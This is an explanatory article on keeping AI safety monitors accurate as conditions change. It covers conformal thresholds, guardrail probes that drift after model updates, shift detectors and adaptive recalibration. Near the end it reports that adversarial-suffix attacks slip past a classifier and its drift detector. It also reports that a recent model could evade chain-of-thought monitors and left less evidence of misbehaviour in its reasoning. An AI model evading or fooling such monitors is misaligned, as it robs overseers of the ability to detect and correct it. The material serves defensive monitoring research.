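# Incremental learning for safety monitors under changing operating conditions

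## What a safety monitor is and why it goes out of date

A safety monitor is a component that watches a learned system while it runs and raises an alarm when failure or harm seems likely. That system may be a neural network that moves a robot arm, finds a runway in a camera image or answers questions in a chat. The alarm lets a person or simpler software step in by stopping the arm, taking back control or refusing the request.

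Safety monitors are older than machine learning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional approach, in which domain experts analyse the hazards, write them down as rules, and build a monitor that checks the rules against measured states. This works where engineers can measure the state and specify the hazard. Nobody can write such a rule over the pixels of an image or the activations of a neural network (the numbers its units pass on), so monitors for learned systems are mostly learned too. Developers fit them to examples so that they pick up statistical patterns that tend to accompany failure. Developers then usually freeze the monitors, while the conditions that produced the examples keep changing.

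Some monitors predict failure directly, and others only flag unfamiliar inputs. Dario and colleagues rightly distinguish the two. Unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, since a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one.

### A risk score and an alarm threshold

Most learned monitors have a risk score and an alarm threshold. The risk score is a number that the monitor computes for an input or a run, and a higher score means more danger. The monitor raises an alarm when the score is at or above the threshold.

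A vision-language-action policy is a neural network that can control a robot arm by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) introduced a monitor that reads such a policy's internal features and estimates, as a single score, how likely the task is to fail, early enough for the robot to stop, backtrack or ask for help. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor of the same kind. Each time the policy issues its next batch of movements, the monitor computes a new score from the policy's features and the fraction of the time limit used so far. The alarm goes off once the highest score so far in the run passes a threshold. When the run ends, the monitor receives one label, either success or failure.

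For language models, the counterpart is a guardrail probe, a small linear classifier applied to the model's internal activations. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies probes that flag harmful prompts, with the threshold set so that 1% of benign prompts trigger an alarm. In this setting, the deployer sees a stream of prompts without labels, so it cannot make many of the updates that a robot's operator could make by observing outcomes.

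### Operating point and ranking quality

Two rates describe how a monitor does in use. The false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of safe cases on which it alarms. The detection rate (recall, true-positive rate) is the share of unsafe cases on which it alarms. The pair of rates that a given threshold produces is the operating point. A monitor has good calibration if the realised rate agrees with the stated one, so a probe set for 1% false alarms that produces 5% is badly calibrated. (In much of machine learning the word means instead that predicted probabilities match frequencies.)

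Ranking quality is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It does not depend on the threshold, and it is usually called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Random guessing gives a value of 0.5.

Suppose three safe runs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and three unsafe runs score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair an unsafe run with a safe one, and the unsafe run scores higher in eight of them (0.4 against 0.5 is the exception). The AUROC is therefore 8/9, about 0.89, wherever the threshold sits:

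| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 8/9 |
| 0.6 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| 0.35 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 8/9 |
| 0.2 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 8/9 |

If every score rises by 0.35 while the threshold stays at 0.6, two of the three safe runs set off the alarm, where none did before, but the AUROC is still 8/9. This is a threshold failure, which is easy to fix by raising the threshold by 0.35 too.

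Changing the threshold cannot fix a ranking failure. Suppose the safe runs keep their original scores while the unsafe ones drop to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Only six of the nine pairs are now in the right order. A threshold of 0.6 still gives no false alarms, but it catches one failure instead of two. Any threshold low enough to catch the second failure, at 0.4, also flags the safe run at 0.5, so no threshold restores the old operating point. Jadhav and colleagues therefore build their monitor with one mechanism for the ranking and a separate one for the false-alarm rate.

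AUROC can also overstate how well a monitor detects failures. In the simulated tasks that Jadhav and colleagues use, every failing run lasts until the time limit, so elapsed time alone predicts failure well. On one suite of tasks, it flagged every failure with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. They therefore compare scores only up to the length of the task's shortest recorded run, which reduces the AUROC of elapsed time to 0.5, no better than chance. They also compare each run only with others from the same task, so that recognising which tasks are hard doesn't raise a monitor's AUROC.

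### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the usual way to choose a threshold. It uses the ranked scores of held-out cases to bound the error rate on a new, comparable case. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the general method. For a monitor with a target false-alarm rate α, the designer fits the risk score on one set of data, then computes it for n safe cases not used in the fitting. The threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of those n scores, where the brackets mean rounding up.

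With 99 safe runs and a 10% target, 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score and the monitor alarms on anything above it. If no two scores are equal and nothing sets a new safe run apart from the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It causes a false alarm only in ranks 91 to 100, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%. This rate doesn't depend on how good the score is. A monitor that drew its scores at random would also have a 10% false-alarm rate, but it would catch only about 10% of failures.

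The calibration cases must be held out from training because a model tends to fit its own training data too well. If the threshold were set using safe runs from the training data, their scores would be too low, so the threshold would also be too low and the monitor would raise alarms too often.

The formula gives a finite threshold only if there are enough safe runs. With nine safe runs and a 10% target, the threshold is the ninth smallest score, which is the largest. With eight, it would have to be the ninth smallest of eight (0.9 × 9 = 8.1, rounded up), so by convention it is set to infinity and the monitor never alarms. A 1% target needs at least 99 safe runs. On real robot arms, Jadhav and colleagues had ten runs to fit each monitor and five to calibrate it, too few for a finite conformal threshold at their 10% target. Their claim of good calibration is based on simulation, where they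 set the first threshold using the successful runs out of 60.

A robot run produces a series of scores, but the whole run has to count as one case. Jadhav and colleagues reduce each run to its highest score. *SAFE* instead uses a threshold that changes during the run. According to *SAFECAST* (2026), this threshold comes from the score curves of successful calibration runs.

Calibrating a monitor on safe runs limits false alarms but not missed failures. Limiting missed failures requires applying the same procedure to unsafe cases. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, tune driver and robot warning systems this way, so that at most a fraction ε of dangerous situations pass without an alert, using as few as 1/ε examples. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives 1/(N + 1) as the lowest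 miss rate that N unsafe cases can enforce, so 25 recorded failures support a bound of just under 4%.

These bounds hold on average over both the draw of the calibration cases and new cases, so the false-alarm rate for a particular set of 99 safe runs can differ from the average. If the runs are independent and the scores continuous, that rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 90. Its standard deviation is about three percentage points, so true rates of 7% or 13% are common. With 999 runs, the standard deviation falls to about one point. The rate can also vary between tasks. For example, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% on four tasks and 30% on a fifth still averages 10% if all five tasks are equally common.

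### What exchangeability adds

The condition that nothing sets the new run apart is called exchangeability. It means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. This condition is weaker than independence. Luo and colleagues give the example of a drive cut into short scenes. Scenes from one drive resemble each other, but each scene alone can be exchangeable with calibration scenes from many other drives, and the bound then holds for each. Missed warnings may still come in clusters, which matters little to a driver who will rarely meet more than one near-collision but matters more to a company with a large fleet.

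Exchangeability fails when the order of the cases carries information. Suppose the calibration runs come from a bright workshop, the lamps later dim, and dim light raises the scores of safe runs. A new safe run will then land in the top ten ranks more than 10% of the time, but the threshold has not changed and the operator still expects 10%. Updating the monitor can also break exchangeability. If someone refits the risk score on the calibration runs, those runs are no longer comparable with the next run, which was not used for training, even if the workshop has not changed.

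### Four kinds of change

Operating conditions are everything that affects the data a monitor receives: the environment, tasks, users, sensors and version of the monitored system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) assumes that the environment of a safety-critical autonomous system will change over the system's lifetime. The effect on a monitor depends on the kind of change.

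In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label (failure or success) given the input, p(y|x), does not. Hodge and colleagues' examples include a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, a camera that has begun to blur, and a car designed for US roads and imported to the UK. The threshold fails if the scores of safe cases drift up or down. The ranking can also fail, because a pattern that separates failures from successes in daylight may not do so at night.

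Replacing the monitored system changes the activations that the monitor reads, even if the prompts or scenes stay the same. Shire and Kim isolate this case by holding the prompts fixed and replacing the language model that the probe reads. A new version that shifts every score by the same amount makes only the threshold wrong, but one that rearranges the features can also make the ranking wrong. On Jadhav and colleagues' recorded robot runs, a frozen monitor ranked little better than chance after a switch, but the task and the policy's weights changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

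The share of unsafe cases can also change while safe and unsafe cases each look the same as before (label shift). The false-alarm rate, detection rate and AUROC stay the same, because each rate covers only one class and the AUROC compares a random case from each. But the share of alarms that are correct changes. Suppose a monitor has a 10% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate over 1,000 runs. If 200 runs are unsafe, it raises 240 alarms, of which 160 are correct. If a better policy leaves only 20 unsafe runs, the monitor raises 114 alarms, of which 16 are correct. The threshold becomes wrong only if someone set it on unlabelled traffic, for instance to flag the top 5% of all prompts, because the number of safe prompts in that 5% depends on how many prompts are harmful.

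Finally, the relation between signals and failure can change, which the literature calls concept shift. For example, when gripper pads wear smooth, a grip that used to hold may slip, even though the image and the policy's activations at the start of the grasp are the same as last month. Or an operator may tighten its rules, so that prompts that used to be acceptable now count as harmful. High scores may then no longer go with the runs that fail, and the set of safe cases used to choose the threshold has changed. If only this relation changes, the inputs look the same, so a check on them alone will miss the shift, and detecting it requires data on outcomes.

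### Freezing, resetting, retraining, updating

A deployer can respond to these changes by leaving the monitor frozen, which is right as long as the change does not affect its scores. A reset discards the fitted monitor, or its threshold, and starts again from recent cases, so it has little data at first. At a 10% target, it has no finite conformal threshold until nine safe runs have come in. Full retraining refits the monitor on all past and new data. That requires storing the data and takes time and computing power, so it tends to happen in rounds, with a stale monitor in between. An incremental update changes the deployed monitor using newly arrived data, without refitting it on all past data, and can be made after every run.

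Incremental updates can cause forgetting, where the monitor loses accuracy or calibration it had under earlier conditions. Suppose a warehouse robot's monitor raises too many alarms on the night shift, and an update raises the alarm threshold until they stop. In the morning the risk scores fall back but the threshold stays where it is, so the monitor misses failures it used to catch. Forgetting can also affect the risk score itself, when weights fitted to the latest runs no longer separate failures from successes in older ones. Freezing the monitor prevents forgetting, while resetting it deliberately discards everything it had learned.

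The lightest kind of update moves only the threshold, as adaptive conformal inference does after each observed outcome. It can fix a threshold failure but not a ranking failure. A deeper update refits part of the risk score, often just the last layer of a network. This can restore the ranking, but a threshold set at the 90th smallest of 99 old scores has no fixed relation to the new scores, so it must be recalibrated.

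The third kind adds to a set of models or accepted regions. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an early monitor with such regions. It stores which neurons were on and off for each training image that the network classified correctly. It raises an alarm when a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern by more than a permitted number of neurons, which works much like a threshold. For the stop-sign monitor on a traffic-sign network, requiring an exact match put 32.9% of validation images outside the stored patterns, and the network had misclassified only 10.1% of those. Allowing three neurons to differ put 4.6% of images outside, and 54.5% of those were misclassified. An update to a monitor like this would add patterns from new conditions. Each addition can only reduce the number of alarms, so a pattern added by mistake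 suppresses alarms on inputs that the network misclassifies.

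## How a frozen monitor fails, and how its failure is noticed

Every update takes effort and risks forgetting, so an operator first has to find out whether the frozen monitor still works. The answer can depend on whether the operator checks the ranking or the operating point. Shire and Kim measured both on guardrail probes as they replaced the underlying language model. The operating point often shifted a lot while the ranking hardly changed.

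### A fixed threshold under a new model

Shire and Kim used 16 pairs of public checkpoints, each an older and a newer version of an open-weight model with at most 9 billion parameters. For each pair, they trained a linear probe on the older version's activations for harmful and benign prompts, and set the threshold so that at most 1% of separate benign prompts reached it. They then ran further prompts through both versions with the same probe and threshold. They repeated the test for two of the pairs on a second dataset, for a total of 18 test cases.

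With 1,000 benign prompts, a threshold set to flag 1% of them depends on roughly the ten highest scores, so a single split would give a noisy estimate. The study therefore trained five probes per case and split the benign prompts 1,000 times into one part to set the threshold and another to test it. A probe "fails closed" (becomes too strict) if its false-alarm rate at least doubles after the update, and "fails open" (becomes too lax) if the rate falls to half or less. These cut-offs were chosen after some of the results had been seen.

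The study has two phases with nine cases each. In the first phase, six of the seven updates replace a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with its instruction-tuned version. The seventh replaces a base model with its next release. The nine updates in the second phase are four new releases of instruction-tuned models and five successive steps of post-training.

In the first phase, the probe became too strict in eight of nine cases. In the second, it became too strict in two and too lax in one, and the other six stayed within the limits. The largest rise came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version, which took the false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. On 10,000 benign prompts a day, that is about 1,500 false alarms instead of 100. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, and in none of the 18 cases did it change by more than that. The table gives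 seven of the cases:

| Update | False-alarm rate multiplied by | Detection rate, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
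| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuning step | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, first to second fine-tuning step | 1.05 | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

(The first multiplier is 17.4 and not 15 because Shire and Kim average the ratios over the 1,000 splits.)

In all ten cases where the probe became too strict, it also caught more harmful prompts, so the damage was extra false alarms. The Mistral-7B-Instruct update is more dangerous because the probe went from missing about a quarter of harmful prompts to missing nearly two thirds, and with so few false alarms, nobody would have a reason to complain. This is only one case, though, and the update also changed the model's configuration. The count of ten is also slightly uncertain, since in four of those cases the range over the splits includes ratios below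 two.

A looser target makes the failures look milder. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the probe became too strict in five of the 18 cases and too lax in one. Five other cases counted as failures at the 1% target but not at 5%. Their multipliers were between 2.1 and 3.2 at 1% and between 1.6 and 1.8 at 5%, so they had merely fallen below the cut-off.

Shire and Kim warn against concluding from the two phases that updating an already instruction-tuned model is safer, because the phases also differ in their data and prompt format. First-phase models received the bare text, while the instruction-tuned models in the second phase received it inside their chat template. The results also depend on how the probe reads the activations. When Shire and Kim used the last position of the prompt instead of an average over its tokens, and reselected the layer, three second-phase cases changed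 class. Two became too lax, one moved back within the limits, and no second-phase probe was still too strict.

In a controlled experiment on how the kind of update matters, Shire and Kim fine-tuned one base model, Mistral-7B, separately on a general instruction dataset (Alpaca) and on safety datasets, with the same number of training steps for each. On a logarithmic scale, the false-alarm rate ended up more than five times as far from its target after training on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF as after Alpaca. After only 25 steps, the rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target with the safety data and 1.6 times with Alpaca. They think safety training pushes benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. They made only one training run per dataset and length, so the variation between runs is unknown.

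### Why the rate moves and the ranking does not

If the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update then raises every benign score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and the monitor flags about 15% of benign prompts.

Now suppose harmful prompts' scores have the same spread as benign prompts' scores and a mean two standard deviations higher. The AUROC is then 0.92, and the original threshold catches 37% of harmful prompts. If their scores also rise by 1.3, the differences between harmful and benign scores don't change, so the AUROC is still 0.92, but the threshold now catches about 83%. These invented numbers are close to the first row of the table. If all scores instead fell by 1.3, the AUROC would still be 0.92, but the threshold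 would flag only about one in 7,000 benign prompts and catch 5% of harmful ones.

A larger spread also causes more false alarms. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation grows by half, the threshold is 1.55 of the new standard deviations above the mean, and 6% of benign prompts reach it.

Shire and Kim's two-moment model applies the same reasoning to real scores without assuming a normal distribution. (The two moments are the mean and the standard deviation.) With μ₀ and σ₀ the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ those after it, the model replaces each old score x with

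μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and then counts how many of the new values reach the old threshold. It uses the mean and spread measured after the update on the same prompts whose false-alarm rate it reproduces. It therefore explains a change that has happened and can't forecast one.

They registered their predictions for the second phase in advance, covering seven layers for each of the nine updates. The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 57 of these 63 cases, or 90.5%, but 41 of the cases were easy to predict because the rate had barely moved. In the 22 where it had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was close in 17, or 77%, while a version that shifts the mean but ignores the spread was close in only nine. In the first phase, where they had made no advance predictions of this kind, the full model was close in 103 of the 120 cases that moved and the version without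 the spread in 32. A shift and a stretch of the scores therefore explain most of the damage, but not all of it.

If that account is right, retraining the probe should help little. When Shire and Kim refitted it on the new model's activations, the AUROC typically changed by less than 0.01. The old probe's direction was still useful, but its threshold was in the wrong place on its scale.

### Noticing the failure after an update

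A deployer who keeps the old prompts can run them through the new model without new labels. Shire and Kim compared several ways of doing this on 156 probes from the first phase, one for each layer they examined. On average, about 103 of these probes were damaged, meaning that their false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved.

One option is to check the monitor's ranking with a rule from an existing benchmark of outdated monitors, which raises a flag if the AUROC drops by 0.05 or more, or falls below 0.70. Another is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a generic test for distribution shift. It measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of benign scores before and after the update, so it reacts to a change anywhere in the distribution.

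Their own check estimates the false-alarm rate before and after the update. Each time, it fits a normal curve to the stored benign prompts' scores, using their mean and standard deviation, and calculates the share of the curve above the threshold. It raises a flag if that share has doubled or halved. A deployer can also directly count how many stored benign prompts now reach the threshold.

| Check | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes cleared |
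|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count on stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The AUROC rule is nearly useless for this purpose. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the most damage but also flags almost half of the undamaged probes, because scores can change a lot in the middle of the distribution without affecting how many reach the threshold. Estimating or counting the false-alarm rate works best and follows most directly from the threshold's purpose. Even these methods make mistakes, partly because only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts reach a 1% threshold to begin with. On the Qwen2.5 update, the estimated rate flagged only about one in three damaged layers.

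Comparing the two models' activations directly doesn't help much either. On a standard similarity measure where 1 means a perfect match, the two Llama base models scored at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-alarm rate tripled. A probe measures activations along a single direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a small shift along that direction barely affects overall similarity.

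### Re-setting the threshold

The simplest repair is to run the stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold to flag the top 1% of their scores. This brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase cases. The repair takes one pass over 1,000 prompts and leaves the probe unchanged.

Re-setting the threshold to give 1% false alarms does not guarantee the old detection rate, because the new rate depends on the updated model's scores. In the Mistral-7B case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 79.1% after it, but with 15% false alarms. With the new threshold, it caught 35.1%. On the second dataset, the detection rate for the same update was 71.3% before the update and 62.6% after the re-set. In the other seven cases, the rate after the re-set stayed close to the old value or rose above it.

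The deployer must have kept the prompts themselves, because old scores can't be used for this. The prompts must also come from the population that the monitor serves, and attackers must not be able to add to them, because a few planted harmful prompts can raise the threshold too high for other prompts to reach. Using unlabelled live traffic instead is risky even without an attacker. Shire and Kim tried keeping the share of traffic above the threshold constant across an update. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic at the same time as the update, this method raised the threshold so much that the detection rate on the first dataset fell to between 20% and 23%.

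Stored prompts work here because the inputs stay the same and only the model changes. If the users change, or the lighting in a workshop, the operator needs fresh cases because the stored ones still describe the old conditions. Choosing a robust threshold in advance is also difficult. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested 24 monitors of image classifiers against nine threats each, such as blur, unfamiliar classes and adversarial attacks. Thresholds worked best when they were tuned on examples of the threat the monitor would face. Without knowledge of that threat, tuning on ordinary data alone worked best, and better than adding the eight other threats to the tuning data. Dang and colleagues suggest that the mixture spreads the scores of correct and incorrect predictions so widely that the resulting threshold suits no particular threat.

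A new threshold also can't help when the signal carries less information. Chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that models of this class could evade these monitors, mostly in tests that instructed the model to do so. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, which quotes the model's system card, Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, even without such instructions. If the evidence is missing from the text, the monitor has a ranking failure.

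### Testing a stream without a known change date

An operator who installs a new model knows when to measure the monitor again, but changes in users, attacks or lighting happen without warning, so a shift detector has to test the incoming cases continually. If it just repeats an ordinary test, false reports accumulate. With a 1% chance each day of falsely reporting a change, and independent days, the chance of at least one false report within 100 days is 63%.

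A test martingale limits the chance that a false report ever occurs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains it as a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. Each new case first receives a p-value, which is the rank of its score among the reference scores, expressed as a fraction. If four of 99 reference scores are higher than the new one, the p-value is between 0.04 and 0.05, and a random number determines its exact value. As long as the new cases are exchangeable with the old, these p-values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of each other.

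The bets start with a wealth of 1. A bet on small p-values multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 turns 1 into 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 turns it into 0.6. For uniform p-values, the average multiplier is exactly 1. No betting strategy can make the expected wealth grow while conditions stay the same, even if it uses everything seen so far. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching c is at most 1/c. A detector that alarms at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks at it.

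The detector takes time to raise an alarm because its wealth has to build up first. Suppose that after a change all p-values fall evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the detector always bets on small ones. The wealth then grows by about 24% per case and takes about 21 cases to go from 1 to 100. Detection takes longer with real changes, because they are less clear and the detector has to find out which way to bet. On three tabular datasets where the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, the martingale of Prinster and colleagues took 116 to 190 cases on average to detect the change, with a false-alarm limit of 1%. A sequential test that tracked the prediction error rate directly, with the same limit, took 537 to 803.

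An operator who accepts occasional false alarms can get a slightly faster detector. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the growth in wealth since every possible starting point and guarantees a minimum average time until a false alarm. When that minimum was set to 20,000 cases, the procedure reacted after 102 to 156 cases.

These detectors rank the size of the prediction error, so they need the true outcome of every case. This works for a forecaster whose errors soon become known, but a classifier that guards a language model gets no such feedback. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests detectors that use only the classifier's scores, on four classifiers that flag harmful prompts. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small networks with 86 million parameters, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion.

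Each simulated stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five other sources: paraphrases of harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, long texts that wrap harmful content in harmless content, public jailbreaks, and prompts with adversarial suffixes (strings of tokens optimised to fool a classifier). The detector measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the first and latest 100 or 200 scores. To set its alarm level, Leong took the largest distance in each of 50 harmless streams and used the 97th percentile of those values. Four classifiers, five sources, two window lengths and 20 random seeds gave 800 runs.

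The detector raised an alarm in every run, but Leong counts only 86.8% of the runs as valid detections. In the rest, the detector raised the alarm before the new prompts arrived, or also raised one on a matching stream of only harmless prompts. With the shorter window, the mean delay was about 40 prompts, though it varied with the combination of classifier and shift. Paraphrases took 28 prompts to detect with DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma, while adversarial suffixes took 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma. A detector tuned on one classifier may therefore perform quite differently on another.

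This detector raised a false alarm on 2.0% to 9.5% of the harmless streams, depending on the classifier, even though each stream was only 500 prompts long. Unlike a test martingale, it has no bound on false alarms that holds over its lifetime. Leong also tried a scanning version of the martingale, which starts a new series of bets at every prompt and keeps the latest 50. Its false-alarm rate was at most 1% on all four classifiers without separate tuning. But this was an easy test, because the test streams were drawn at random from the same 500 scores that served as the reference, and Leong doesn't claim a proven bound for the scanning version either. The scanning version was also much less sensitive on the large classifiers. When shifted prompts rose gradually to 20% of a Llama Guard stream, it detected the shift in 13% of runs, compared with 97% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector.

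Small, persistent changes are even harder to detect. In a simulation with DeBERTa-like scores, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector caught the change in at least 80% of runs only when 20% of the prompts in the stream were shifted. CUSUM, a classical method that keeps a running sum of small deviations, did so with 4% shifted, after about 930 prompts. CUSUM's reliability in practice is unclear, because on harmless traffic from mixed sources, one run of the experiment gave a false alarm on every stream and another gave one on 6.6% of them. Leong could not reconcile the two results.

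### A detected shift need not mean a worse monitor

Leong's shifted prompts are mostly harmful, while the reference prompts are harmless. Even a perfect classifier would give the harmful prompts higher scores, which is enough to set off the detector. As Leong acknowledges, the 86.8% therefore measures how well the detector detects changes in scores. The experiment didn't measure whether the classifier had become less accurate.

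Harmless variety can also look like a shift. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the detector's false-alarm rate on DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm threshold on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%.

A shift can trigger an alarm even when it improves coverage. Prinster and colleagues simulated a change in the population of a medical spending survey after 500 cases and tracked how often a prediction interval contained the true value, with a target of 90%. After the change, the coverage of the ordinary intervals rose, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm. The alarm was correct because the martingale tests for exchangeability, and the new cases did differ from the earlier ones. An operator who retrained or reset the monitor at every such alarm would discard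 good calibration.

The opposite error, missing a real failure, is worse. Leong took 22 prompts with adversarial suffixes that had made DeBERTa score them as safe, and fed them into the stream. The detector on DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because a successful attack produces scores that look like those of harmless prompts. The same prompts set off the detector on Llama Guard in 14 of 40 runs. All the runs reused the same 22 prompts, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't estimate how often it occurs. A second classifier can help. In a separate test with 49 inputs that DeBERTa scored as safe after an attack, comparing its scores with Llama Guard's flagged 37.

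*WATCH* tries to separate harmless from harmful shifts by adjusting for changes in the inputs. One martingale monitors only the inputs. Once it detects a change, the method weights each old case by how much more common such inputs have become. If young patients now make up more of the population, errors on young patients in the old data count for more. A second martingale then tests whether new prediction errors are consistent with the reweighted old cases. In the medical spending example, this second martingale raised no alarm, and the prediction intervals became narrower while still reaching 90% coverage.

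The combination of signals also suggests a cause. If only the martingale on prediction errors alarms, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far for the weights to correct. Prinster and colleagues showed this limit by brightening photographs. When they mildly brightened fewer than half of the images, only the standard martingale alarmed. The weighted one did not alarm when they brightened 60% of the images more strongly, but it did when they brightened 70% severely.

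The 1/c limit on false alarms now requires the weights to be right, as well as the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same. It also requires that the data not depend on the order of past cases, though they may depend on which cases occurred. Earlier versions of the paper left out this condition, and the corrected version includes a counterexample with three observations. According to the paper, its experiments are unaffected because the condition holds automatically in the setting they test.

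Estimating the weights can fail without any visible sign, as Leong found when reweighting the calibration cases of the four safety classifiers after an alarm. The usual method trains a simple classifier to tell old inputs from new ones by their internal features, and derives the weights from its output. For three of the four safety classifiers, this simple classifier separated old from new perfectly, which is easy with hundreds or thousands of features and only a few hundred examples. It scored every old case as entirely unlike the new ones, so all of them received the same minimum weight and the reweighting had almost no effect. Compressing the features to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised coverage on the public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again.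 These improvements come with no guarantee, because in theory reweighting corrects only for a change in inputs, and here the labels changed too, since all of the calibration prompts were harmless and all of the new ones counted as harmful.

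## Moving the alarm threshold as outcomes arrive

When a workshop slowly darkens, the robot's operator cannot say exactly when conditions changed and has no stored runs that match the new ones. But the operator usually learns how each run ended, and a simple feedback rule can use those outcomes to adjust the threshold gradually, without first detecting a change.

### Adaptive conformal inference

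The rule comes from forecasting. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed it for models that predict a number and put an interval around it. An error is a case where the true value falls outside the interval, and the user chooses a target error rate α, such as 10%. Split conformal prediction would choose the interval's width once, at the 90% point of the calibration scores (here, the sizes of past prediction errors). Adaptive conformal inference, or ACI, replaces the fixed 10% with a working error level α_t, which starts at α₁ and changes after every case:

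1. The method issues an interval based on the 1 − α_t quantile of the scores. A lower level gives a wider interval.
2. The true value arrives. If it lies outside the interval, err_t is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
3. The level for the next case becomes α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t), where γ is the step size.

With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.005, an error lowers the level by 0.0045 and a correct interval raises it by 0.0005. One error cancels nine correct intervals, so the level has no overall trend when 10% of the intervals are wrong. If errors become more frequent, the level falls and the intervals widen until the error rate returns to about one in ten.

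Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the volatility of 12 share prices. They show four in detail, chosen because fixed-level intervals had clearly failed there. For Fannie Mae, for example, these intervals missed the volatility of the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, coverage over windows of 500 trading days stayed within the range that chance would produce at a 10% error rate.

### Adding up the updates

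The long-run bound follows from adding up the updates. Over T cases, the level changes by γ times the difference between αT and the number of errors. Rearranging gives

number of errors − αT = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / γ

The left side is the number of errors above the target. The right side stays small because the level is bounded. When the level is below 0, the interval is infinitely wide, so there are no errors and the level rises. When it is above 1, the interval is empty, so every case is an error and the level falls. No update is larger than γ, so the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The number of errors can therefore exceed αT by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ.

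With a target and starting level of 0.1 and a step of 0.005, this bound is 0.105/0.005 = 21, so ACI makes at most 21 errors beyond 10% of the cases, however long the stream is. Over 200 cases, that allows up to 41 errors instead of 20, so the average error rate can exceed the target by 0.105. After 2,100 cases, it can exceed the target by at most 0.01.

The bound is looser in the other direction, where too few errors mean that the intervals were wider than necessary. There can be up to 0.905/0.005 = 181 errors too few, so it takes 18,100 cases to guarantee an average no more than 0.01 below the target. The published bound uses the larger number for both directions.

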